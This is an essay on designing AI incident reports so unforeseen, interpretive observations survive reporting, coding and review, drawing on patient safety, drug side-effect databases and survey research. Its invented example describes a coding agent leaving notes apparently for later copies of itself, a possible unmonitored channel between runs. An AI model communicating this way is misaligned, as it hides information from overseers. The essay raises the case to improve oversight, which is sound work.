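# How to design AI incident reports so that unforeseen and interpretive observations are kept

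## What does an incident report do, and where can an observation be lost?

An incident report is a written account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, sent to people who can look into it. Airlines, hospitals, railways and nuclear plants collect such reports. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System dates from 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics write to NASA, the space agency, which removes every name before the account goes into a database. Health care borrowed the practice from aviation around 2000, but Macrae argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2015) that it lost much of what made reporting work there. AI was the last of these fields to adopt incident reporting. Private groups run public databases that accept cases from anyone, and new laws in the European Union, California and New York require some developers to report incidents.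 *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the legal definitions of an AI incident differ.

A workable definition of an incident is an event that caused real-world harm, or could have but did not (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). Events of the second kind are called near misses. Medicine sometimes defines near misses more narrowly. *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (2020), from the World Health Organization (WHO), defines a near miss as an incident that never reached the patient, as when a nurse connects the wrong unit of blood and someone notices before it flows. If the blood does flow but happens to be compatible, WHO calls that a "no harm incident". Wei and Heim's definition of a near miss covers both cases. People collect near misses on the assumption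 that they have the same underlying causes as real injuries. This is plausible, though Leape and Abookire (2005), in *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems*, noted that nobody had proved it.

### The path of a report

Leape and Abookire describe a case in which someone in an intensive care unit connects an oxygen tube to a patient's intravenous line, and air enters the bloodstream.

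Somebody has to notice the event, which is easy here because the patient is in danger. To report it, that person must then recognise it as the kind of event the system is for and decide that a report is worth the time and possible trouble.

The reporter then fills in a form, which in most systems has two parts. In the structured fields, the reporter picks from a fixed list or enters a set value such as a date. In the free text, also called the narrative, they describe the event in their own words. WHO's recommended minimum for a new system is eight structured categories, including the time, the place, the type of incident, its outcome and the reporter's role, and a free-text part.

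Then someone codes the report by assigning it to a category in a taxonomy, the system's fixed set of categories. The reporter may do this by choosing from a menu, or an analyst or software may do it later. Most taxonomies include a residual category, usually "other", for reports that fit nowhere else. The oxygen case is labeled a "tubing mix-up" and goes into a database, where an analyst can search for it and compare it with similar cases from other hospitals.

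Finally, someone may act on the report. The hospital on its own might order staff to label all tubing, a remedy that Leape and Abookire call weak and cumbersome. A national body that has seen the same mix-up many times can ask manufacturers for connectors that do not fit each other. Coding makes this possible because it classifies an incident in one unit as an example of a problem that could happen anywhere.

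It also loses information, even in a case this simple. The investigation found that the two connectors looked alike, that staff had left the oxygen tube hanging loose after an earlier treatment, and that the lights were dim. The words "tubing mix-up" leave out all of this. An analyst who later wonders about lighting will find it only if the form had a field for it, or if someone described it in the narrative and someone else reads that narrative.

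### Counting and discovery

Reporting systems serve two purposes that are easily confused. One is to count known problems, for example to find out how many wrong doses each ward gave this quarter and whether that is more or fewer than last year. The other is to discover problems that nobody knew about. This means looking for signals, which are pieces of information that suggest a possible new hazard and call for investigation but do not yet prove anything.

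Wei and Heim divide the purposes differently, into learning from incidents and holding companies to account. They conclude that a single system rarely does both well, because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering what they know. Counting and discovery conflict even when nobody fears punishment, because they place different requirements on the form.

Incident counts are comparable only if everyone answers the same questions from the same set of options, and both stay unchanged for years. Fixed fields suit this well. Reporters can fill them in quickly, and Leape and Abookire point out that analysts can add them up at lower cost than narrative, which somebody has to read and interpret. Discovering new hazards depends on the reporter's own words, because nobody can write a menu option for a hazard that nobody has thought of. According to Leape and Abookire, most authorities therefore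 want some narrative in every report, and a few think only narrative gives real insight into what went wrong.

Discovering a hazard also takes fewer reports than finding a trend: three or four may be enough, rather than hundreds or thousands. If a few people report that the free-flow protection on a certain infusion pump can fail, an expert who reads their reports knows enough to warn other hospitals and call the manufacturer. When Leape and Abookire described the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American body, a small group of pharmacists there read every report and sent out warnings every two weeks. The institute's alerts helped remove concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill if injected by mistake, from the shelves of US nursing units.

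This conflict grows over time, because revising a taxonomy makes new reports hard to compare with old ones, while leaving it unchanged means that more incidents fit none of its categories. When England replaced its national database of patient safety reports, the new taxonomy used different concepts, and NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events service data principles* (2021) warned users against comparing data across the change. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. That classification would now put most incidents under "other".

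Counting is still useful. Counts tell a health service which recorded problems are most common and where to spend money first. They can also lead to a kind of discovery. Leape and Abookire mention an American accreditation body that issued an alert on surgery at the wrong site after reports of it rose sharply over two years. But a count can reveal a change only in something already on the list, and it is a count of reports, not of events. NHS England's principles state that its data do not give the actual number of incidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and considers the aviation system's reports generally unfit for measuring distributions or trends, but possibly "very effective for identifying hazards". Voluntary reports are therefore often less suited to counting, the purpose that most shapes the structured fields, than to identifying hazards.

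### An invented example

In this invented case, an engineer at an AI company works with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision. While looking for something else in the project's shared files, the engineer finds short notes from the agent that read as if it wrote them for later copies of itself. The agent has permission to write in those folders, so the notes break no rule, and they have caused no damage. One possible explanation is mundane: the model learned from many programmers' comments, which often address whoever will work on the code next. A more worrying possibility is that separate runs of the agent may have begun to pass information through a channel that nobody set up or monitors. The engineer can't tell which explanation is right, or whether it matters.

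This observation is novel, meaning that the company's taxonomy has no category for it at the time. The taxonomy might include "data leak", "unauthorised access" and "harmful output", but the notes are none of these. The observation is also interpretive, meaning that it depends on the engineer's judgement of what something means, beyond what any instrument or log records. The log shows when the agent created the file and what it contains. The engineer thinks the words seem meant for a later copy, but a colleague could read them differently.

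An observation can have one of these properties without the other. The failing pump was novel before the first alert, but it needed little interpretation because the fluid ran when it should not have. A nurse's impression that a colleague had misunderstood a handover is interpretive, but a category such as "communication" probably already exists for it. The agent's notes are hard to report because they are both novel and interpretive. The engineer has no category for the observation, and because it involves judgement, the engineer or anyone who handles the report later can easily decide that there was nothing to report.

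### Five points of loss

An observation like this can be lost at five points. The person who made it may never report it, or the form may have no question that prompts it. The event may not meet the reporting threshold, which defines the events people may or must report. Coding the report into categories may change the observation's meaning. Finally, the observation may arrive intact but go unread.

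Where anyone has measured, the most common loss is that nobody reports the event. WHO cites studies in which reporting systems picked up 7–15% of the events that harmed patients. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) traced known cases of harm among hospitalised Medicare patients back to the hospitals and found that half appeared in neither incident reports nor any other surveillance. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, for 46% of the missed events, staff said they had not considered them harm. Trained reviewers could identify these injuries from the outside. If staff don't report those, an engineer with an odd feeling about a text file is unlikely to file a report. Designers cannot rely on automatic monitoring to fill the gap either.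 Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Suppose the engineer does open the form and finds fields for the time of the incident, the system affected, the error and the damage. The notes have built up over weeks, and there is no error or damage to enter. *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* describes the same mismatch in hospital software, where reporting systems are built around separate events, identifiable errors and visible harm, while many digital problems are ambiguous or keep recurring without immediate consequence. A form can allow for such problems, as England's national service does by accepting "risks to patient safety", where no incident has yet occurred, and "outcomes of concern", where nobody is sure that an incident played a part. Without categories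 like these, a conscientious reporter may conclude that the observation belongs somewhere else.

Even when the form has room for an observation, the report may fall below the threshold for submission. Most systems set a threshold, such as serious injury, and with good reason. Leape and Abookire warn that a system that asks for every error may get more reports than it can handle. But a threshold can exclude a lot. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the companion to the HHS inspector general's study, found that of 94 harm events hospitals had captured, federal or state rules required them to pass on only 15, and they passed on five. The agent's notes involve no harm at all, so under a rule that requires harm they would not leave the company, whatever the engineer wrote.

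An observation lost in coding is harder to notice, because the report still exists. An analyst who has to choose a category for the notes might choose "unexpected file changes", which is accurate but leaves out the one feature that made the engineer write the report. Anyone who later searches by category for agents that communicate with each other will not find the report, and it will appear in the monthly chart as one more unexpected file change.

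Even if the engineer's sentence survives all this intact in the free text, it may go unread. WHO mentions one large English hospital whose staff file 30,000 reports a year, or about 80 a day. For England as a whole, Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England patient safety event data quarterly publication* gives 829,300 recorded events for January to March 2026. NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance* puts the number of records reviewed by the clinicians who look for new risks at national level at around 32,000 a year. The two figures may not come from the same year, but together they suggest that the national team reads roughly one record in a hundred. Local organisations also do their own reviewing, and the national selection sensibly favours deaths, severe harm and certain grave errors, and includes everything that patients and the public send. A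 single incident can be enough to start a wider search, and these searches take in several thousand less harmful records a year. A harmless oddity reported by a member of staff is most likely to reach a national reader through such a search, which begins only after the team has learned from something else what to look for.

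## How does a fixed list of categories lose something nobody foresaw?

When nobody reads most of the narratives, analysts find reports by category. They pull up every report in one category, or they notice that a category's count is rising. An observation that nobody foresaw has no category of its own, so the person coding it must put it in another one, and that choice affects whether anyone will find it again. The list of categories sometimes also changes what the reporter writes, before anyone codes the report.

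### Absorption into the nearest category

People who categorize incident reports can rarely add a category when a report doesn't fit, unlike a botanist, who can name an unknown plant and add it to the classification. The software requires a category, more reports are waiting, and an existing option usually comes close enough, so they pick that one. So the engineer's report about the coding agent's notes gets filed under "unexpected file changes".

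The loss shows up when somebody looks for patterns. Drug safety gives the clearest numerical example, because regulators screen large databases of suspected side effects for reactions reported unusually often with one drug. One measure they use is the reporting odds ratio, which compares four counts.

| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a | b |
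| All other drugs | c | d |

The ratio is (a/b)/(c/d). If the reaction makes up the same share of reports for this drug as for all the others, the ratio is 1. A high ratio is a reason to investigate whether the drug causes the reaction, but it does not prove that it does.

Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports, of which 20 describe a new reaction. Among 100,000 reports for all other drugs, 10 describe it. The odds ratio is (20/980)/(10/99,990), or about 204, which any screening would pick up. Now suppose the database has no code for the reaction, so coders put it under a broad code for nervous symptoms that already holds 50 reports for the drug and 5,000 for the others. Those are about 5% of the reports in each group, so without the new reaction the broad code's odds ratio is about 1.02, which is nearly neutral. With the new reports, the code holds 70 and 5,010, and the ratio rises only to (70/930)/(5,010/94,990),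 or about 1.4.

A careful statistician might still notice the raised ratio, because its 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1.1 to 1.8 and so excludes 1. But a database with thousands of drugs and codes will produce many such ratios by chance, and few people would investigate this one first. If the drug had only 5 reports of the reaction instead of 20, the reaction would have a ratio of about 50 under its own code. Under the broad code the ratio would be 1.1, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.5, which gives no reason for suspicion. Leape and Abookire thought that three or four reports could be enough to reveal a hazard. Absorption does the most damage at this early stage, when a warning would be most useful.

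The damage also depends on how many reports the broad code already holds. If it had held only 1 report for the drug and 100 for the others, adding the original 20 and 10 would have left a ratio of about 19, which is still striking. Large, general categories hide the most, and a coder in doubt can most easily defend choosing them. The same calculation applies to any database that records a product and a category for each report, including one where the product is an AI model.

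### Burial under "other"

A coder who won't force an observation into a category that doesn't fit can choose the residual category. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of how classifications work in practice, Bowker and Star (1999) count "the ubiquitous 'other'" among what they call garbage categories, where people put things they do not know what to do with.

"Other" is often the more accurate choice because it records that nothing on the list fitted, but the reports filed there may have nothing else in common. A new hazard is grouped with illegible entries, duplicates, unrelated complaints and ordinary incidents whose reporter was in a hurry. A large "other" category makes the hazard harder to detect, just as the broad code for nervous symptoms did. A rise in the total might mean that a new problem has appeared or only that the menu has become harder to use, and the total alone is not enough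 to tell which.

Coders also differ in when they stop looking for a matching category and choose "other". Suppose three engineers on different teams each find notes that the agent seems to have written for later copies of itself. One files the report under "unexpected file changes", another chooses "data leak" because the notes mention a customer's project, and the third chooses "other". Three reports in the same category might have been enough to start an investigation, but each category has gained only one.

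The advantage of a residual category is that someone who reads everything under "other" each week will come across things the taxonomy lacks. But giving a recurring problem its own heading takes more than adding an option to a menu. Bowker and Star point out that working classifications become deeply embedded in practice and technology, so a new category can mean changes to software, training and the charts that managers compare from year to year. Weekly reading also finds only what people file under "other", which the survey experiments below suggest is much less than it should be.

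### One interaction in several boxes

Some observations fit several categories and still lose their meaning, because the problem lies in how several things worked together. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (Jabin, 2026) gives an example from hospital software. A doctor enters a medication order, and the system lets it through twice because of the screen's design and the constraints of the surrounding work. Someone notices the duplicate and corrects it before it harms the patient.

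Depending on the classification, a coder might record this as a medication error, a user's entry mistake, a workflow issue or a software design problem. Each of these is partly right. The duplicate arose from the combination of this screen and this way of working, and a doctor with more time or a system that checked for repeats might have prevented it. If the form permits one answer, the coder can record only part of what happened. If it permits several, the record lists the factors as though each had contributed separately. Jabin calls this fragmentation, the first of four limits that he thinks every classification of such incidents has.

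Hospital staff also seem to find tick-boxes for contributory factors unhelpful. Lear, Averill and colleagues (2025), in *Co-producing a safe mobility and falls informatics platform*, write that reporters rarely tick them because the taxonomies seldom reflect the complex ways factors combine to lead to an incident. Much of this information is therefore recorded only as free text, which hospitals largely leave unused when an incident causes no harm.

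Jabin's last limit comes from the same splitting. Many taxonomies separate technical failures from "use errors", and the doctor's second entry is the easiest part of the event to see. A coder can record it as a use error without meaning to blame anyone. If many coders do this, the totals will make it look as if doctors need training, and the hospital may train them without fixing the screen that accepts duplicates.

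### Lost sequence and spread

Jabin's other two limits concern time and scale. The record of the duplicate order may be tied to the moment someone detected it. It will probably leave out the decisions made when the hospital set up the software, the shortcuts that staff developed afterwards and the sequence in which these combined. A date field does not help much, because a single date could not show later runs of the coding agent reading earlier notes and behaving differently because of them.

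If several wards use the same settings, each may report its own duplicate orders, and the database will show separate incidents instead of one fault with many effects. This is more likely with AI systems than with most technologies, since thousands of customers can be using the same model on the same day.

Jabin argues that these limits come from classification itself, which turns changing processes into separate, comparable units. In his view, finer categories move the losses around without removing them, and using a language model to code the narratives doesn't remove them either. The model's output is still a set of categories, and it may repeat the same simplification on a larger scale. His paper is a viewpoint with no new data, and the duplicate order is a simplified illustration, so the paper doesn't estimate how often such losses happen. The general claim is true almost by definition,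 since a category that kept every detail would be a copy of the report. In practice the size of the loss matters, and design can change it. Jabin accepts that links between related events and structured narratives improve the record. His objection to language models applies to software that sorts reports into categories, and applies less to software that compares the narratives directly.

### What people report when they see a list

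A fixed list of categories can lose an observation when someone codes an accurate report. It can also shape the report itself, because in many systems the reporter sees the list before writing. Survey researchers have studied this effect with split-ballot experiments, in which comparable groups of people get different versions of the same question.

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a comparison that Schuman and Presser published in 1979. One group answered an open question about what they would most prefer in a job. The other group chose from a card with five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Only 1% of answers to the closed question fell outside the five categories, compared with nearly 60% of answers to the open question. Those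 answers included pleasant work, good conditions and simply liking the job, none of which was on the card.

The card also changed how popular the answers it listed appeared to be. Advancement drew 17.2% of the closed answers, while only 1.8% of the open answers mentioned promotion. Accomplishment drew 59.1%, against 21.3% for its nearest open equivalent, stimulating work. Men also appeared more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but only in the closed version.

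To test whether the original list was simply a poor one, Schuman and Presser built a new list from the open answers and ran two more experiments. The improved options still covered only 58% of what people said when they answered freely. This suggests that revising an incident taxonomy based on last year's narratives would improve it but not fully fix it.

Adding an "other" option to the form may not be enough to keep what the list leaves out. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a similar setup in a poll that asked voters after the 2008 US presidential election which one issue had mattered most to their choice. When interviewers read out five issues and let people volunteer a different one, only 8% did. Among people who heard no list, 43% gave an answer that was not among the five. If the two groups held similar views, hearing the list removed roughly four in five of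 the unlisted answers. The economy gained most, chosen by 58% of people who heard the list and 35% of those who didn't.

Voters in that poll had to volunteer an unlisted issue themselves. Schuman and Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, explicitly invited people to do so. They asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The closed version of the question deliberately listed four problems that people seldom mentioned unprompted: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. It also told people that they could name a different problem if they preferred. Even so, 60% chose one of the four, compared with 2.4% who named one in the open version. The invitation helped somewhat, since up to 40% of people went outside the list, but nearly everyone in the open group had given some other answer.

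Krosnick (1999) concludes in *Survey Research*, a review of the field, that people tend to choose among the listed options even when the best answer is missing. An "other" box therefore captures some unforeseen answers but misses many. If few reports are filed under "other", the list may be nearly complete, or reporters may have settled for a listed category.

A list of options can also change an answer for the better. A voter who hears "the economy" may realise that it mattered more than the issue that first came to mind, and an incident menu can remind a nurse to mention a faulty alarm. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that well-made closed questions sometimes get more valid answers than open ones. In their later book, as quoted by the publisher Rosenfeld Media, Schuman and Presser found no strong support for the idea that open questions are better, but they thought that dropping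 them entirely would be "a serious mistake".

Open questions also lose answers, because people skip them. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes that open questions can take more effort than short closed ones, and that people may answer incoherently or avoid answering when no interviewer is there to clarify the wording. Asare-Marfo's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that the share of people on Pew's regular survey panel who leave an open question blank ranges from 3% to just over 50%. A form with only one large empty box could therefore also lose the engineer's observation, if the engineer left it blank or answered incoherently.

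### From questionnaires to incident forms

None of these experiments used an incident form, and a fixed list probably distorts survey answers more than it distorts incident reports. Someone answering a poll may have no firm opinion until the interviewer asks, whereas a nurse who reports a wrong dose already has a particular event in mind. Seeing "patient fall" on a menu seems unlikely to lead many nurses to report a fall that never took place. Most incident forms also have a narrative field, where the nurse can record what happened even if the category is badly chosen.

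The format of a question can affect even factual answers. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which researchers asked people a series of yes-or-no questions about whether their family income was more than a given amount. When the amounts started at $5,000 and went up, 37.5% of people reported an income of $15,000 or more. When they started at $25,000 and went down, 63.7% did. If the order of the questions can change reported incomes that much, a menu of categories can plausibly change a nurse's account of why a pump alarm went unanswered.

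A fixed list loses interpretive observations even more easily. The engineer who finds the agent's notes is unsure what they mean, like the voter without a settled opinion. A menu option such as "unexpected file changes" gives the engineer an interpretation, and one modest enough that no colleague will question it. People also often fill in incident forms alone at the end of a shift. Pew Research Center notes that people who complete a questionnaire by themselves tend to choose items near the top of a list, so it shuffles many of its lists. An incident menu that keeps its options in a fixed order will favour the same few every time.

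My best guess from all this would be that cueing is weak for plain events and strong for ambiguous ones.

 

Survey researchers can check with little extra work whether a fixed list of answers has missed something, using a method Schuman proposed in 1966. Singer and Couper (2017) describe it in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*. After a closed question, the interviewer asks a random subset of people an open question about why they chose their answer. Because the subset is random, the results hold for the whole sample, and the explanations can reveal answers outside the expected range. An organisation that collects incident reports could do much the same by reading a random sample of the narratives under each category.

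### A taxonomy that coped with a pandemic

One study seems to contradict much of this. Purchase et al. (2023), in *Analysis of applying a patient safety taxonomy*, asked whether an existing classification of safety incidents could handle COVID-19, which its designers had not foreseen. WHO had activated emergency codes for COVID-19 in its classification of diseases, so the incident classification might have needed new codes too.

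The classification was PISA, short for Patient Safety, which a group at Cardiff University developed for primary care from 13,600 reports and refined over nine years. Its codes cover what happened, why it happened, what harm followed and how severe it was. Coders can also record the events in order, which partly addresses Jabin's complaint about lost sequence.

Purchase et al. applied PISA to accounts of incidents from the first months of the pandemic, 148 from a survey of UK patients and 117 from a reporting platform used by French general practitioners. While coding them, the researchers listed ideas that seemed new, including "Shielding patient", "Service unavailable due to COVID-19" and "Patient fearful of attending healthcare service". Eight specialists discussed the list online for an hour and a half and agreed that PISA needed no new codes.

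The French doctors reported 48 delayed diagnoses, and in half of them the coders recorded "patient behaviour" as a contributing factor. According to the narratives, this was often because patients or their families were afraid of catching COVID-19. In one case, a patient was vomiting blood and the practice repeatedly advised calling the emergency services, but her daughter was afraid that her mother would catch the virus in hospital. The patient died seven hours after the first call. The coders recorded a delayed diagnosis, an environmental hazard and the behaviour of the patient or family. None of these codes mentions fear.

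Purchase et al. acknowledge that PISA does not capture the reasons behind such behaviour. So absorption did occur, but the group judged it acceptable and had good reasons for keeping the taxonomy short. Analysts could use a high count under "patient behaviour" to choose which reports to read more closely, and would find the reasons for the behaviour in the narratives. The specialists also worried that if every eventuality had a code, many codes would go unused and the system would be harder to work with. Fear of infection in hospital was not new either, since patients had felt it about MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics.

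However, they depend on someone reading the narratives, which the study's design ensured. Patients and doctors wrote in their own words instead of choosing from PISA's list, so the list could not influence them. Trained coders then read every account, knowing that a pandemic was under way and looking for ideas that the codes lacked. An analyst with only the totals would have learned that patient behaviour contributed to half of the delayed diagnoses. The analyst could easily have concluded that patients were careless, much as the term "use error" suggests careless doctors. That could have led to a campaign telling people to follow medical advice, although they needed reassurance that the hospital was safe.

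A good part of the result therefore comes from having trained coders work from free text, and some of the rest comes from the breadth of the codes. "Patient behaviour" covers nearly anything a patient does, so it will seldom fail to fit, and a good fit is weak evidence that nothing was lost. Three of the eight specialists who served as judges had helped to develop PISA, so the judging was not entirely independent.

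The same classification did need new codes elsewhere. Purchase et al. cite a study of safety incidents in UK prisons, where researchers added "security priorities" and "lockdown rules" to the contributing factors. Lockdowns are a permanent part of prison health care, so later researchers would want to count them again. That may be why they got a code when fear of COVID-19 did not. Again, the researchers could add the codes only because they had read accounts that the existing codes did not cover. Researchers can read every account when there are a few hundred, but not at the scale of England's national service.

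## What does free text contain that the categories miss?

To learn what coding omits, someone has to compare what people wrote with the categories coders chose. Drug regulators rarely release the records needed for this. The best documented exception concerns paroxetine, an antidepressant known in Britain as Seroxat. British general practitioners wrote an estimated 4.7 million prescriptions for it in 2001.

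### How a Yellow Card became a database entry

Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, to collect reports of suspected side effects. For its first four decades it accepted reports only from health professionals. A doctor filled in a card with the patient's details, the drug and dose, the start and end dates of both the drug and the reaction, and a description of what happened. Most cards went straight to the medicines regulator (since 2003, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, or MHRA), but drug companies sent in some on doctors' behalf.

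Staff then transcribed the card and matched each reaction on it to a term in a standard vocabulary, so a card that mentioned three reactions could produce three entries. Software calculated the "onset time", the number of days between the first dose and the start of the reaction. The database listed the reactions to each drug, with a count for each. By the end of 2002 the regulator had received 8,625 cards about paroxetine, and its staff had recorded 19,017 reactions from them under 1,067 terms.

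In October 2002 the BBC broadcast a documentary about paroxetine, and viewers sent in 1,374 emails. Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues (2002), in *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs*, read these alongside 862 messages from a website where people discussed stopping the drug. In both collections, the most common and most distressing effect of stopping was what users called "electric head", a feeling of small shocks inside the skull, often with a whooshing sensation. Many found it hard to explain to a doctor. One wrote that their doctor had attributed it to their anxiety returning.

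The regulator had also received reports of these shocks. Health professionals had filled in 52 Yellow Cards describing electric shock sensations after a patient stopped paroxetine. The printout of reactions had no line for them because coders had put them under "paraesthesia", the medical term for tingling or pins and needles. The printout listed seven reports of "electric shock", but in the section for injury and poisoning, as if an electric current had injured the patients.

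Medawar, a policy analyst, and Herxheimer, a clinical pharmacologist, then persuaded the regulator to release the individual records. In *A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users* (2003), they examined 1,370 reports of withdrawal reactions and 91 of suicidal behaviour, which included suicides, attempts, suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The reports covered 1990 to 2002.

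The word "electric" appeared in only 56 of the withdrawal reports, about 4%, although users described electric shocks more often than any other sensation. Much of the loss therefore probably happened before coding, when patients didn't mention the shocks or doctors wrote down something more familiar. Coding then hid many of the remaining reports. In February 1993 the regulator sent doctors a short notice about the first 78 reports of withdrawal symptoms. The notice listed dizziness, sweating, nausea, insomnia, tremor and confusion, but not electric shocks. Medawar and Herxheimer found five reports of electric shocks among those 78, compared with three of insomnia, three of tremor and two of confusion. A doctor who relied on the notice would have had little reason to connect a patient's description of shocks with the drug.

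### Days since the first dose

A more serious problem was that the database recorded onset times only from the first dose. From the emails, Medawar and Herxheimer had come to suspect that patients were in most danger when the level of the drug in their bodies changed, whether because they had just started it, changed dose or stopped. To test this on the Yellow Cards, they needed to know how long before each event the dose had last changed.

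One record gave an onset time of 18 days, but the doctor had written that the patient's dose doubled after two weeks and that he hanged himself on the fourth day of the higher dose. Another gave an onset time of 181 days for a man who killed himself four days after stopping treatment abruptly. Anyone who sorted the reports by onset time would have counted both as late reactions, unconnected with any change in treatment.

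The database lacked onset times for most of the suicide reports. Where it had them, 16 events fell within a week of the first dose. When Medawar and Herxheimer also read the free text, they found 22 events in the first week, 11 after a dose increase and 16 during withdrawal, a total of 49 of the 91 reports.

This pattern does not show that changes in dose caused the suicidal behaviour. Doctors start an antidepressant or raise the dose when a patient is getting worse, and depression can return when treatment stops, so some of these patients would have been in danger at those times anyway. Medawar and Herxheimer had also formed their theory before they sorted the reports. Still, they had found a signal in the doctors' own sentences that nobody could have found by searching the onset field.

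### What the regulator replied

The MHRA replied to Medawar in September 2004 with a letter, *Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), and a detailed analysis of the paper. It agreed that "paraesthesia" did not accurately reflect what patients had felt, and said it would ask the organisation that maintains the vocabulary to change the term's place in it. It also accepted that the reports under "electric shock" were errors, which staff had now corrected. The software calculated the onset times from the dates on the card. Staff were supposed to delete any misleading ones, but had not always done so.

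The MHRA rejected several other criticisms. Medawar and Herxheimer had counted four reports of withdrawal coded as "travel sickness" as errors. The MHRA explained that its database at the time converted "motion sickness" to "travel sickness", so the coders had followed the rules. Staff had also gone back to doctors for more details on 38 of the 91 suicide reports, but the released data did not include this, so Medawar and Herxheimer had seen almost no sign of it.

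The MHRA's main defence was that the codes serve as an index to the reports and do not replace them. The database holds an image of each original card. When staff investigate a possible risk, they search under every term that might be relevant and read everything, including the cards. The agency also pointed out that it had identified a possible signal of suicidal behaviour with this class of antidepressants in the early 1990s. Yellow Cards could not confirm or refute the signal because the reaction resembles the illness the drug treats, so the agency had turned to clinical trials and population studies.

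This is a good answer to the charge that coding destroyed information, but staff look up the original cards when they already have a risk to investigate. The codes and counts help them decide which risks to investigate, and a symptom whose reports are filed under a broad term such as "paraesthesia" is less likely to be chosen because of the dilution calculated in the previous section. The "travel sickness" reports raise a similar problem. Every coder followed the rules, but the reports still ended up under a heading where nobody studying withdrawal would think to look.

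The MHRA had known that some patients on these drugs became suicidal, but Medawar and Herxheimer said it had missed the connection with changes in dose. The agency answered a broader claim than this. It replied that the free text recorded dose changes where doctors had mentioned them, and that reports of this kind could not establish a cause. Both points are correct, but neither shows whether anyone at the agency had noticed the pattern.

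### What patients added

Until then the MHRA had refused reports sent directly by patients because it considered a medical interpretation of the reaction vital. By the time it replied, it had accepted an independent review's recommendation to take them. After a pilot, it opened the Yellow Card scheme to patients throughout the UK in autumn 2005. Medawar and Herxheimer had argued for this, but so had many others, and a government committee had considered the idea as early as 1983.

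Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, compared 5,180 patient reports from the next two years with 20,949 from professionals. The median description of the reaction was 45 words long in patient reports and 15 in professional ones. In a varied selection of about 400 reports that they read closely, 47% of patients described how the reaction had affected their lives, compared with 12% of professionals. Some of the most striking accounts came from people who felt electric shock sensations.

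Patients and professionals also reported different problems. Together they reported about 41,000 combinations of a drug and a suspected reaction, and only 10.6% of these appeared in both groups' reports. Avery and colleagues merged the two sets and looked for reactions reported unusually often with one drug. They found 508 statistical signals that neither set had produced by itself, but lost 186 that the professionals' reports had produced on their own, because adding reports changes the baseline for judging each drug. The merged set contained 47 signals of serious reactions that the official product information did not mention, while eight from the professionals' set disappeared.

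Patients took longer to report, with a median delay of 104 days compared with 28 for professionals, although more than 60% of patients' reports lacked the dates needed to calculate the delay. A scheme that relied on patients alone would therefore probably receive some warnings late.

### Wrong category or no category

The paroxetine records contain two faults that are easy to confuse. One is miscoding, such as filing a withdrawal symptom under mains electricity, which a second person can correct by checking the code against the text. The other is that the database had no field for the time since the last change of dose. Coders could not record it, and checking their work would not have fixed the omission.

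The two faults need different remedies, so it matters which is more common. Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Complications*, measured both in a German registry of stroke patients whose doctors had removed a clot from a brain artery. The registry covered 18,069 people at 30 hospitals. Staff recorded complications at four points, from the procedure to a check 90 days later. Each time, they could fill in structured fields for the common complications and describe any others in free text. The researchers used a language model to label the 9,146 text entries that contained a medical description, then compared the labels with the structured fields. They counted each complication at most once per patient at each point, and left out deaths.

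| Where staff recorded the complication | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in free text, though a structured field existed | 1,345 | 8.2% |
| Only in free text, and no structured field existed | 7,546 | 46.1% |
| Only in a structured field | 6,736 | 41.2% |
| In both | 732 | 4.5% |

Free text was thus the only record of 54.3% of the complications. In 85% of those cases the form had no field for the complication, so hospital staff used the free text as the registry had intended. The other 1,345 complications, which did have a field, are still worth recovering because they add about a fifth to what the matching fields recorded.

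Pneumonia was the most common complication that had no field. It affected 11.6% of the patients, more than any other complication except bleeding inside the skull. Doctors have long known that pneumonia often follows a stroke, so it was novel only in the sense that this registry's list left it out. If the registry had added a field for it and staff had always used it, the share of complications found only in free text would have fallen from 54% to 41%. The 54% figure therefore depends heavily on this registry's list of fields, and other registries could get very different figures.

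The labels seem fairly reliable. On 300 entries the researchers had set aside, the model scored 96.5% against the agreed judgement of two clinicians, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed labels. The clinicians saw the model's labels before settling on their own, which may have raised the score. Some labels are also broader than they sound. "Myocardial infarction", for example, includes patients who had only a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

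Asperger and colleagues then checked whether the extra detail helped to predict who would die within 90 days. Adding the complications from the free text raised the model's score from 0.815 to 0.833, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This gain disappeared once the model also included the severity of patients' symptoms when they left hospital. But a hospital that wants to prevent pneumonia still needs to know who had it, which a severity score does not record.

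### Deaths under other headings

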